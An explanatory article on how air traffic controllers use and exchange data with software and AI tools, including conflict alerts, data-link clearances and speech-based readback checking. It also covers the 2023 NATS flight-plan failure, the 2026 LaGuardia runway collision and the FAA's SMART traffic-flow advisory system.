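# Data exchange between AI systems and air traffic controllers: human-machine interaction and accountability

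## How controllers keep aircraft apart, and what machines already do

Air traffic control is the ground service that prevents aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. Licensed controllers follow aircraft on radar or through the windows of a tower and give pilots instructions by radio. They work for an air navigation service provider, the body that runs air traffic control in a country or region. In the United States that is the Air Traffic Organization of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in Britain it is mainly the company NATS. The service began at Croydon Airport near London in 1920. It later added radar, and then several layers of software that predict where aircraft will go and warn when two will come too close.

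Newer software, some of it using AI, also proposes what to do about it. How well people work with such proposals, and who is accountable when one turns out badly, depend on how the job is divided.

### One flight, from gate to gate

Suppose an airliner is about to leave Boston for Atlanta. The first people to affect its journey may be traffic managers, who never speak to the pilot. Their task, according to *Section 1. General* of the FAA's handbook for controllers, is to "balance air traffic demand with system capacity". If thunderstorms have cut the number of landings Atlanta can take, traffic managers can hold the flight at the gate and assign it a departure time. The tower must then get it airborne between two minutes before that time and one minute after. Traffic managers also use SMART, the AI system that the FAA has taken nationwide, as Broderick (2026) reported in November in *FAA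 turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*. Keeping the aircraft apart remains the controllers' job, as the chief executive of SMART's developer stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

At the gate, the pilot calls clearance delivery, a position in the tower, and receives a clearance (any instruction or permission that a controller gives a pilot) containing the route to Atlanta. The pilot repeats the clearance aloud, and the controller listens for mistakes. Pilots and controllers repeat this readback process throughout the flight because a misheard altitude can put two aircraft at the same height. A ground controller then directs the airliner along the taxiways, and another controller in the tower clears it for take-off.

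Once the flight is in the air, the tower passes it to a terminal radar controller, who handles the climb away from the airport and then passes it to an en route centre. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. The flight crosses several sectors on its way south. At each boundary, one team hands it to the next at a point and level that the two have agreed.

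At least two people work a busy sector. The radar controller talks to the aircraft and issues clearances. The planning controller (in American usage, a radar associate) looks further ahead and arranges with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave. Unlike a traffic manager, the planning controller shares the duty of keeping individual aircraft apart. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* lists that duty first for both positions. It also states that there are "no absolute divisions of responsibilities" and that the team as a whole answers for the sector. When traffic is light, one person does both jobs. If an incident raises the question of which controller should have acted on a warning, the starting point is that both were responsible.

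Arrivals begin to queue near Atlanta. FAA software computes when each flight should cross a given point, and controllers have to get it there within a minute of that time. They choose whether to slow the aircraft or give it a longer route, and they may miss the time if meeting it would bring two aircraft too close together. A terminal controller lines the flight up with the runway, a tower controller clears it to land, and a ground controller directs it to the gate.

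### Separation, and ensuring separation

The separation minimum is the least distance that controllers may allow between two aircraft. En route, it is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one airliner may fly directly above another if they are 1,000 feet apart.

The required sideways distance varies with the quality of the radar picture and the size of the aircraft. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* allows 3 miles close to an airport's radar antenna. It allows 2.5 miles between aircraft already lined up on final approach if several conditions are met, including that landing aircraft clear the runway within 50 seconds on average. The distances are longer behind a large jet because its wake can overturn a light aircraft. A small aircraft landing behind a heavy one needs 6 miles.

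Two airliners heading straight for each other, each flying at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they would cover the five miles between them in less than 20 seconds.

For that reason, controllers learn a stricter habit than meeting the minimum. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), NATS teaches trainees that they must *ensure* separation, which means issuing clearances that keep the aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. The researchers come from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research.

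When a pilot wants to climb through the level of another aircraft whose path will cross theirs, the controller may calculate that the two will pass six miles apart and approve the whole climb. If the calculation is right, the aircraft stay beyond the minimum separation. But the wind can differ from the forecast, the pilot can be slow to respond, or someone else can be talking on the frequency when the controller needs to correct the climb. The controller can instead clear the aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the other one, and approve the rest of the climb after the paths have crossed. The two would then pass safely even if the radio failed in between.

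The cautious method takes a little more fuel and time, so a program that searches for the shortest or smoothest path will tend to avoid it. Both programs that Carvell and colleagues tested in Project Bluebird failed their safety assessment on this point, although neither broke the separation minimum.

### What the tools do

A controller's main tool is the radar display, which shows each aircraft as a symbol with a label giving its call sign, height and speed. Older displays mixed raw radar echoes with computer-generated data. Fully computer-drawn displays had become the norm by the time EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic organisation, issued its guidelines on conflict alerts, so even the most basic view of the traffic is produced by software.

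The flight strips are beside the display, one for each aircraft. Controllers use them to record the aircraft's route, its level and the clearances they have issued. Some towers and the NATS training college still use paper strips. Electronic strips and lists hold the same information in a form that other programs can use. If a controller speaks a clearance but forgets to enter it, any program that relies on the entries will keep predicting a flight path that the pilot no longer intends to follow.

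Three kinds of program look for conflicts, which are predicted losses of the separation minimum. The article *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* in SKYbrary, an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety, compares how far ahead they look.

| Tool | Looks ahead | Works from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alert | Usually 1–2 minutes | Radar position and height, usually assuming that the aircraft holds its present track | Last-minute warning |
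| Tactical controller tool | Up to 5–8 minutes | Radar data, flight plans or both | Checking clearances and resolving conflicts |
| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to 20–30 minutes | Flight plans and the clearances that controllers have entered | Planning |

Short-term conflict alert is the simplest of these. In its basic form, the program extends each aircraft's current track in a straight line and warns the controller if two aircraft would soon come too close together. It exists because a controller who is busy with one part of the sector can miss a conflict in another. The program projects only a short way ahead because aircraft turn and level off, so longer projections produce more false alarms. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research, the alert is hardest to tune around airports, where aircraft turn often and fly closer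 together. EUROCONTROL classes the alert as a safety net and advises providers to ignore it when they work out how many aircraft a sector can handle.

Controllers routinely use medium-term conflict detection when planning. The American version, described in the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, combines flight plans, radar tracks, forecast winds and the performance of each aircraft type. It displays a red alert when it predicts that two aircraft will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, and a yellow one for distances between 5 and about 12, according to the FAA glossary entry reprinted in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*. The controller still has to think of a remedy, but can test a different altitude or route by entering it as a "trial plan", which the program checks for new conflicts before anyone speaks to the pilot.

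European researchers have tried reversing that last step. A "what-if" tool checks a change the controller is considering, much like an American trial plan, while a "what-else" tool displays conflict-free alternatives without waiting for a request. The researchers tested both in simulations and in a shadow-mode trial, in which software processes real traffic without influencing it. *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks*, published by the programme's sponsor, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, reports larger separation margins and better awareness among controllers, and says the what-else tool was most useful in dense traffic.

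### Alerts, advisories and automatic actions

An alert warns of a problem without proposing a solution, such as that two aircraft will pass four miles apart in six minutes. An advisory proposes a particular action, such as turning the first aircraft ten degrees to the right, which a person may accept, change or refuse. In an automatic action, the software itself sends the instruction to the aircraft. Some tools fall between these categories. A what-else display narrows the options without choosing one, and the arrival times that American controllers have to meet set the result but leave the method to the controller.

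Nearly all the tools controllers use to separate aircraft today belong to the first category. In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues wrote that air traffic control remains a manual task, with tools that identify conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". Judging by the FAA's instructions for its planning tool, that tool fits the description. So do the current tools at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-western Germany. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes them as limited to detecting conflicts. ARGOS, the planned replacement, would propose the best solutions and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out.

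The January statement is probably too strong as a claim about every control room in the world. SKYbrary lists suggested manoeuvres as an optional feature of the tactical controller tool, "depending on local implementation", though it names no centre that uses them. Pilots have had machine advisories for decades. TCAS, the collision avoidance system aboard airliners, directs them to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously near. SMART's arrival later in 2026 does not contradict the statement, because SMART advises traffic managers on routes and schedules.

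Systems that advise controllers on separating individual aircraft are mostly still in trials. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, described a trial in which eight en route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, handled simulated traffic over three days. They first worked with conflict detection alone. In other runs they also received advisories, either from an AI system that had learned from real controllers' decisions or from a method based on expert judgment. The organisers considered it too early to give results.

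The division between fixed rules and machine learning follows a similar line. Short-term conflict alert compares projected positions with set thresholds, and medium-term detection calculates paths from flight plans, winds and aircraft performance. Even the ARGOS prototype finds its solutions by hand-written rules of thumb, according to Carvell and colleagues. Apart from SMART, the AI projects closest to daily operations deal with narrower tasks, many of them at airports:

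- At Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi Airport, engineers have tested Aimee, a system that analyses live camera images of the airfield and draws the controller's attention to possible conflicts. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reported on the tests in 2025.
- Singapore's aviation authority is developing a clock that counts down the safe gap between two departures. The Straits Times' *New AI tool to automate Singapore air traffic control* gives the scale of the problem: 49 combinations of aircraft types, with gaps from 60 to 180 seconds. An Airbus A320 has to wait 100 seconds behind a Boeing 777. A 2020 study found that controllers there may leave slightly more than the minimum, and that the amount varies from one controller to another.
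- Maastricht uses automatic speech recognition in its training simulators, where it reduces the need for staff to play the pilots, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC marks significant milestone in student air traffic controller training*.

### What a controller has to know

Controllers speak of "having the picture", which researchers call situational awareness. The usual definition comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will develop.

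On a radar screen, perception might mean noticing that one aircraft is at 33,000 feet and descending, and that another is level at 31,000 feet on a crossing track. Understanding means recalling that the first aircraft is cleared down to 29,000 feet and so will pass through the other's altitude. Projection means working out that, at 1,000 feet a minute, the descending aircraft will be less than 1,000 feet from the other's height between one and three minutes from now, and that their paths will cross in two minutes. A controller can read every label correctly and still miss the conflict by failing to project. A conflict alert provides the projection, but a controller who has not taken in the rest of the traffic will not know which way it is safe to turn the aircraft.

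Software that also proposes the solution to a conflict could change the controller's job. It could reduce the controller's say in the decision, since someone with a few seconds to accept or refuse a turn has less choice than someone who devised it. Controllers could also know less about the surrounding traffic, which they have to study to work out a solution but not to accept one. Finally, the software could change who is accountable for the outcome. The FAA's list of sector duties covers the people at the desk but does not mention the company that wrote the software or the managers who installed it.

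## The data that passes between aircraft, computers and controllers

Suppose the airliner from Boston is now at 35,000 feet over Virginia, and the controller wants it at 31,000 before it enters the next sector. The instruction takes a few seconds to give, but choosing it safely requires data from the aircraft, the airline and several computers, any of which can supply a wrong number.

### From the aircraft to the screen

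Ground radar prompts the aircraft's transponder, a radio unit, to reply with an identifying code and the altitude. Most airliners also broadcast their satellite-derived position about once a second, a technique called ADS-B. Software at the control centre merges these reports into one track and then uses the code to match the track to a flight plan. The airline filed this plan hours earlier, and it gives the call sign, aircraft type, route and requested level.

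If a pilot sets the wrong code, the aircraft can end up with another flight's label. A faulty sensor can send the wrong altitude, and the conflict alert will then use that altitude too. The usual defence is for a pilot who calls a new sector to state the aircraft's altitude, which the controller compares with the label.

Airlines, airports and traffic managers need much of the same information, and they increasingly get it through System Wide Information Management (SWIM), a shared network with standard data formats. Ten organisations would need 45 separate links to connect each one directly to every other. With SWIM, each organisation publishes its flight, weather or airport data once, and the others subscribe to what they need. When Boston changes a departure time, Atlanta and the airline receive the new time without anyone retyping it. A mistake would reach them just as quickly, and they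 would catch it only by comparing it with their own records. SWIM carries information for planning, while clearances reach the pilot by radio or data link.

The next step is to predict the aircraft's path. Ground software usually has to estimate how steeply an airliner will descend, because it lacks the aircraft's actual weight and the speeds the crew have chosen. The flight management computer on board has both. Newer equipment can send that computer's forecast to the ground as a list of up to 128 points, with a predicted height and time at each. If the list leaves out a turn that is in the ground system's route, either the crew or the centre has the wrong route, and the controller can find out which before the aircraft reaches the turn. But the forecast is based only on what the crew have programmed, so it goes out of date as soon as the controller issues a new instruction.

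The controller now sees the aircraft's label, its predicted path and any conflict the software has found along that path. For our flight, the controller tests a descent to 31,000 feet, sees no conflict and decides to issue the instruction.

### Sending the clearance as text

The controller can speak the instruction or send it as text through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). All American en route centres use CPDLC around the clock, according to the FAA's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* (2026). The controller selects the flight and the new level, and the system sends a standard message telling the crew to descend to 31,000 feet and stay there. The message appears on a cockpit display with a short list of possible replies.

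The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* defines the crew's replies to controllers. WILCO ("will comply") means that the crew understand the instruction and will follow it, and UNABLE means that they cannot. STANDBY means that an answer will follow shortly, so the exchange stays open and the controller cannot yet count on the crew to comply. ROGER, the correct answer to a free-text message, means only that the message has arrived, so the FAA forbids controllers to put instructions in free text.

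Crews also have to recognise which messages are clearances. They can identify a clearance because it offers WILCO, STANDBY and UNABLE as replies and never contains the word "request", according to the *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), which the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, publishes for airlines.

The pilots' union ALPA, in *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, tells its members that a WILCO or UNABLE reply to a text clearance replaces the spoken readback unless the controller asks for one. Text prevents a pilot from mishearing a flight level, but it makes some other errors harder to catch. A spoken readback includes the level, so the controller can check it, whereas a pilot who misreads the level or sets the wrong one on the autopilot sends the same WILCO as a pilot who got it right. And if the controller picked the wrong aircraft from a list, nobody repeats the call sign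 aloud. The crew may query an instruction that looks odd, but they will probably accept one that looks reasonable.

The benefits are easiest to see before departure, when a clearance can contain a long route. The FAA's *In-Service Decision Briefing* (2020) credits text departure clearances with preventing more than 111,400 readback errors and saving 2.02 million minutes of radio time between June 2016 and December 2019. These clearances covered about 7.28 million flights, which means they prevented about one error for every 65 flights and saved about 17 seconds of radio time per flight. The number of errors must be an estimate, because prevented errors can't be counted directly.

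During flight, crews usually answer a spoken instruction within seconds, but they may not answer a text until they have finished something else. The FAA therefore tells controllers not to use text for anything urgent unless voice is unworkable. With text, controllers also cannot hear the pilot's tone of voice, which can reveal doubt or stress. Pilots on a shared frequency hear one another's clearances and occasionally notice that two of them conflict, but they cannot check text clearances this way because only one crew sees each message.

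Changing an instruction is also harder. If the controller sends the descent and then spots another aircraft, the crew may not have answered the text yet. FAA rules require the controller to give the new instruction by voice, and to cancel the text only after the pilot has acknowledged the change. If the controller can't tell whether a clearance arrived, the FAA requires them to keep protecting the airspace the clearance covers. For this descent, the controller would have to keep other traffic away from every level between 35,000 and 31,000 feet until the crew responded.

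Late messages are especially dangerous because a descent instruction that was safe when the controller sent it may be unsafe three minutes later. Aviation Tech Today reported that the FAA had fixed a fault that twice delayed en route messages, and the FAA's *ENR 7.2 Data Link Procedures* include a function that monitors messages for such delays. The service still has gaps. In August 2026 L3Harris told operators that the New York and Washington centres had temporarily stopped sending routes by text, and described a new practice of ending an aircraft's data link session after four message failures in a row. Controllers therefore need to be ready to return to voice at any time.

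Text can even add to radio traffic, as it did over the North Atlantic after oceanic clearances moved from voice to text in December 2024. The data link delivered the messages, but some crews misunderstood the procedure and answered wrongly or late. The control centre at Gander in Canada reported "a significant increase in frequency congestion, pilot errors and ATC workload", according to the business aviation association NBAA (2026).

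Controllers gain a written record. A crew can reread a complicated route instead of relying on memory, and a relief controller can see exactly what the previous one sent. Investigators and courts can also use the record.

### Checking what the aircraft does

After our crew reply WILCO, software can compare the radar track with the cleared route and level, and warn the controller if the aircraft leaves either one. Some ground systems can also read the altitude the pilot has selected on the autopilot. If the controller cleared the flight to descend to 31,000 feet and the pilot selected 30,000, the mismatch can appear on the controller's screen while the aircraft is still thousands of feet above both altitudes.

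CPDLC adds a check at sector boundaries, where the aircraft's equipment reports the altitude the crew believe the controller assigned. If that altitude differs from the one in the ground computer, the FAA requires the controller in radio contact with the flight to resolve the difference by voice.

These checks work only if the computer has the right clearance to compare against. The computer already has any clearance sent as text, but the controller has to type in a spoken one. If the controller says 310 but enters 300, the program will warn about a pilot who is following the spoken instruction correctly.

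### Speech recognition on the radio

Speech recognition could remove that typing. The software transcribes the controller's words and picks out the call sign, the kind of instruction and the value. It then fills in the electronic flight strip for the controller to confirm. It can also pick out the same details from the pilot's readback and compare them with the instruction.

Developers often measure speech recognition software by its word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong as a share of the words spoken. This can be misleading because the rate counts every error equally. Dropping an "ehm" from a readback leaves the clearance intact, but turning "two four zero" into "two five zero" changes the transcribed level by 1,000 feet. Even software that gets each word right 95% of the time would transcribe a ten-word clearance perfectly only about 60% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

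A controller needs to know how often the software gets the whole instruction right and how often it assigns the instruction to the right aircraft. A mistake in the call sign can be worse than a missed instruction, because it puts a correctly transcribed clearance on another flight's strip, where other programs will use it. Developers can reduce such mistakes by matching the audio against the flights that radar shows nearby. *ATCCaps* (2026), which presents a speech dataset built around call signs, lists several earlier studies that use this approach. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) addresses the added difficulty of accents.

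Some newer systems pass the transcript to a language model, which checks whether the readback is correct. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) uses worked examples to teach a model to sort differences between the instruction and the readback by their consequences. A hesitation or "two-fifty knots" for 250 knots is harmless. A missing heading is an error, because the controller cannot tell whether the aircraft will fly the right track.

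*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller system. A small classifier first sorts each exchange into a known kind of readback or marks it as unknown. The system then looks up similar instructions and gives them to a language model as examples. The model compares the intent and critical values of the instruction and the readback, explains any mismatch and proposes a correct readback. The classification was right 91.05% of the time, and the system corrected 96.63% of the faulty readbacks.

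Those figures are for whole exchanges, which makes them more useful than word error rates, but the dialogues were partly synthetic. The same accuracy would also produce many false alarms over a working day. Suppose a controller hears 1,000 readbacks, ten of them wrong, and the software judges 91% of each kind correctly. It would catch nine of the ten errors and raise about 89 false alarms, so roughly nine warnings in ten would be mistaken. Deng and colleagues note that HAAWAII, an earlier European project that checked readbacks in Icelandic en route traffic, faced the same trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. A live system would have to do much better than 91% on correct readbacks before it was practical for controllers to stop for each warning.

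### Cameras, and a test that combines them with speech

Camera systems can show objects that have no transponder, which gives controllers data that a radio-based system lacks. At Heathrow, NATS uses Aimee to tell controllers when a landing aircraft has left the runway, which matters when low cloud surrounds the top of the tower and hides the ground. The controller still decides whether to clear the next flight. Darkness, rain, glare or a blocked view can spoil the picture, and surface radar or a pilot's report may then be the only way to catch any resulting error.

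*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built to test cameras, speech recognition and aircraft position data together. A person can play the pilot or the controller while software monitors for conflicts. Other developers can swap in their own speech, camera or decision software and rerun the same scenarios.

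In a scenario called "bad readback accepted", the tower clears an aircraft to land on runway 01. The pilot reads back runway 19, which is the same strip of tarmac approached from the opposite end. The controller misses the mistake and answers "roger", so the readback procedure fails even though both people completed every step. Later the controller clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01, which puts the two aircraft in conflict.

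The software has two chances to notice. It can compare the runway numbers in the radio messages, and it can find both aircraft in the camera images and position data. A mismatched readback combined with activity on the runway produces a caution. An occupied runway with an arrival eight seconds away or less produces a warning. If no such rule applies, the program calculates a score:

S = 0.50V + 0.35A + 0.15C

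V is the camera evidence that something is on the runway, A is the evidence from radio messages and C is the evidence from the wider situation, each between 0 and 1. A score of 0.75 produces a caution, and 0.50 a milder notice. Radio evidence alone can contribute at most 0.35, so under this formula the software issues no alert about a suspicious message until evidence from a camera or the wider situation supports it. A language model can reword the caution or notice but has no part in deciding whether to issue it.

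Garib and colleagues tested four kinds of runway conflict, with ten runs of each. On average, the first warning came 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Speech recognition was the slowest part, at 5.9 seconds, while image processing took 0.4 seconds. An aircraft landing at 130 knots travels about 500 metres in 7.7 seconds. The cameras typically first detected an object at about 125 metres, a distance the same aircraft would cover in under two seconds.

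The researchers had not tried to make their example system fast, so these times are a starting point for comparison. They had also not yet run controlled studies with pilots or controllers. The tests show that software can catch an error that both people missed, but not whether a controller would hear the warning in time, believe it and know what to do.

### One flight plan stops two computers

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped automatic flight-plan processing at NATS for nearly six hours. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the plan was valid and the airline had filed it correctly.

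The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris Orly and would cross British airspace. EUROCONTROL's central system converted the flight plan to the European format, added waypoints (named positions along a route) and sent it to Britain. A NATS program called FPRSA-R then had to extract the British part of the route for the controllers' screens.

The program found the point where the flight would enter British airspace and began searching for the exit. It accepted only exits that were also in the airline's original plan, so it rejected the first candidate, SITET, a waypoint that EUROCONTROL had added, and the second, ETRAT. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The program accepted it because the original plan also contained a DVL, but that one was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the flight would pass thousands of miles before Britain.

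The program calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and shut down for the same reason. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

The two computers stood in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, which protected the system against a broken machine or a power cut. But both ran the same software, so the backup made the same mistake.

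The engineers on duty could see that both systems had stopped, but not which message had caused it. They restarted the software, and it failed again. A separate message switch deleted a message only after FPRSA-R had finished processing it, so it kept the flight plan at the front of its queue and sent it again every time the engineers restored the connection.

Several things slowed the search. It was a public holiday, and the engineer with more specialised knowledge was on call at home. A full restart required someone on site, and that engineer arrived more than three hours after the failure. A more senior engineer did not recognise the fault message, and NATS lacked clear documentation of how its systems were connected. After more than four hours, NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes. The solution was to move the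 flight plan into a different queue.

Controllers had flight data stored for the next four hours, but it risked becoming less accurate as flights changed their routes, speeds and levels. Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 800 that the system normally processed in a busy period, so they concentrated on aircraft already in the air. NATS cut the number of flights to match, at one point to 30 an hour across British airspace. The review found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, which affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

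People had several earlier chances to prevent the failure. NATS had told the manufacturer that the software must handle duplicate waypoint names, but the programmers left out the necessary logic and testing did not reveal the omission. Later tests showed that the original 2018 version would have set the flight plan aside for a person to process and continued processing the others. That version had a separate check for nonsensical results, which NATS did not know about. The check was lost when the manufacturer rewrote the software in 2021. The regulator had audited neither version.

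NATS defended the decision to shut down, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, but the review panel concluded that the system should have been better able to isolate the data that stopped it. The panel's view seems stronger, since the 2018 version could already isolate such data. Frequentis Comsoft also agreed that, with hindsight, the design should not have let a plan that had stopped the main system reach the backup.

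### A fire truck without a transponder

The NATS failure set off an alarm, but on 22 March 2026 the surface surveillance system at New York's LaGuardia Airport kept running with vehicles missing from its picture. That night, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck on the runway, killing both pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, gives a timeline in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

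Two controllers were on duty in the tower. One was coordinating the response to an emergency involving another aircraft, so the other was giving instructions on both the ground and runway frequencies. At 23:35:07, that controller cleared the jet to land on runway 4. Seven emergency vehicles were gathering to cross the same runway. One of them called the tower at 23:35:47, but a simultaneous transmission blocked the call.

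At 23:37:04, with the jet about 130 feet above the ground, the controller cleared the fire truck and the vehicles behind it to cross. The truck's crew read the clearance back and began to move. At 23:37:12, and again at 23:37:20, the controller told the crew to stop. The collision happened about four seconds later.

LaGuardia had a system called ASDE-X, which combines radar with signals from transponders to show controllers the traffic on the ground. It can also sound an alarm when it predicts a collision. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder. Radar detected them intermittently while they waited, and they stood so close together that their echoes kept merging and separating. At the time of the accident, the display showed two targets for the seven vehicles. The system had no reliable track for the truck, so it could not match the truck's path with the jet's. The NTSB reports that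 the FAA reviewed the data and found that ASDE-X gave the controllers no visual or audible alert.

The same system did warn the truck. ASDE-X controls red lights at the runway entrances, which come on when an aircraft approaches. The lights depend only on the aircraft's track, and the system was tracking the jet well. The lights where the truck was waiting came on at 23:36:51, before the controller gave permission to cross. They stayed on until the truck had almost reached the runway, and went out about three seconds before the collision because the system turns them off just before a landing aircraft passes. The truck's crew followed the controller's clearance, which conflicted with the red lights.

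They could also hear the radio, but it did not quickly make the situation clear. The crew member operating the truck's water turret heard "stop stop stop" but did not know whom it was for until a later call named the truck. The jet's cockpit voice recorder also picked up the crossing clearance, seconds before the aircraft reached the runway.

A transponder on the truck would have given ASDE-X a much better track, but it is uncertain whether an alert would then have come in time. The truck started moving only about 17 seconds before the collision, and five seconds later the controller was already calling for it to stop. Two days after the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators needed to do more work to find out whether an alert could have prevented it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

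A readback checker would not have helped, since the crew had correctly understood an unsafe clearance. Software that tracked both clearances might have detected that the controller had cleared a jet and a truck to use the same runway. But it would have had to work faster than the example system in AIRHILT, because a warning 7.7 seconds after the crossing clearance would have arrived at almost the moment the controller first said stop.

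The missing transponders were a known weakness. In May 2025, the FAA had encouraged airports to fit vehicles with them, and the Port Authority, which runs LaGuardia, began testing them at Newark that December, according to CBS News. After the accident, it began equipping vehicles at LaGuardia, Newark and John F. Kennedy airports. According to Fortune (2026), 35 American airports have ASDE-X, and a vehicle without a transponder could leave a similar gap at any of them.

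## AI advice on routes and schedules: the American SMART system

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) predicts where air traffic will build up and recommends different routes and departure times. Traffic managers who use it often have hours to notice a mistake, because many of the flights they are planning have not left the gate, whereas the controllers at LaGuardia had seconds. A wrong recommendation would most likely cause delays and crowded sectors, and controllers would still have to keep the aircraft in those sectors apart.

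### The contract and the launch

In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence, a software company in Boston, a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers already used Flyways AI, a similar product from the company, to plan their airlines' flights. The FAA's task is harder because it has to fit every airline's flights into the same airspace. For example, the best route for each of 30 flights may be through the same gap between two storms, which may not have room for all of them.

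The contract covers two systems, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) and SMART. FMDS will replace the decades-old software at the Command Center, the FAA's national hub for managing traffic flow. FMDS uses flight plans, airline schedules and aircraft positions to estimate where demand will exceed capacity, so that managers can adjust schedules and routes. SMART is an addition to FMDS that looks for such problems before flights depart. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), staff now often have to search numerous screens and spreadsheets for this information, which the new systems will put on one platform.

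The FAA started using SMART while FMDS was still in development. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bryan Bedford, the agency's administrator, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that SMART was a part it could already test with airlines. The test began on 21 September at the three large airports around Washington. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to expand it slowly and said travellers might not notice a change by Christmas. The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation, ending around 20 December, but it extended SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, after 50 days.

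### From forecast to control centre

Suppose our flight from Boston to Atlanta is due to leave at 4 p.m. At noon, SMART predicts that thunderstorms will block part of the airspace over Virginia by 5 p.m., and that flights avoiding them will crowd into the sectors further west. It draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, winds, runway closures, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing. SMART might recommend delaying our flight by 20 minutes or sending it along a different route.

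FAA specialists in Washington study the forecast and send a recommendation to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center forwards it to the affected facilities, where local managers decide whether to use it, according to AVweb. If they agree, controllers will see the flight arrive at a different time or from a different direction. SMART cannot take control of an aircraft, and pilots still receive their clearances from controllers.

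At the launch, the FAA said its staff would review every recommendation. How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewers can check, and the FAA has published little about that. Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* found no stated criteria for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, and no details of the SMART training that local decision-makers had completed.

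The specialists in Washington can look for bad inputs, such as a runway still listed as closed in SMART after it has reopened, and compare the predicted storm with other forecasts. Confirming that a proposed route is the best one would be much harder, because that depends on where hundreds of other flights will be several hours later.

Command Center staff see traffic across the whole country, so they can notice that two recommendations would send traffic to the same place, or that one conflicts with a restriction already in force. Managers at the local facility know more about their own sectors. If a controller has just gone home sick, they may know before the staffing data changes, and they can refuse the extra flights. But a refusal could push those flights into a neighbouring centre's airspace, and the local managers may have no good way to judge whether that would be worse.

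Three reviews also give less protection if all the reviewers rely on the same forecast. The backup computer at NATS failed because it ran the same software as the main one. People are more flexible than a backup computer, but if SMART puts the storm in the wrong place and the reviewers look only at SMART's map, they will probably all miss the error.

Checking SMART's advice against another source can lead reviewers to reject good advice if the other source is wrong. Bedford told the House subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He said SMART's predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. If SMART had been right that day, a careful reviewer would have seen that its forecast disagreed with the older weather picture and might have rejected its advice. Reviewers need a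 record of how often each forecast has been right to know which to trust.

They also need time. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* explains that the software updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change. A recommendation at noon leaves four hours to consult the facilities along our flight's route. If the storm speeds up and a new recommendation appears at 3:40 p.m., they may have time to do little more than accept or reject it.

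### Who makes the plan

Duffy, Bedford and the developer all stress that people make the decisions. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that "the AI does the math" and that the traffic manager judges the result. That fits the review process the FAA describes, although SMART can change which people make the plan.

Managers at a control centre who expect a crowded afternoon can work out their own remedy and discuss it with the Command Center, but with SMART they may instead receive one that specialists in Washington have already chosen. They can refuse it, but someone else has decided which problem to tackle and which flights to move. The Command Center already coordinated traffic nationally, so SMART would extend this central planning. The size of the change depends on how often local managers still start with their own plan, which the FAA has not reported.

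Airlines could also lose some control over their schedules. They currently decide when their flights leave, and the FAA deals with the resulting congestion. WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported that Bedford told a Senate hearing earlier that year that the FAA needed to manage this itself instead of letting airlines "simply schedule however they want". The Transportation Department wants to identify delays up to months in advance. Moving a departure by ten minutes at that stage could prevent a queue, but it could also make the airline's passengers miss a connection.

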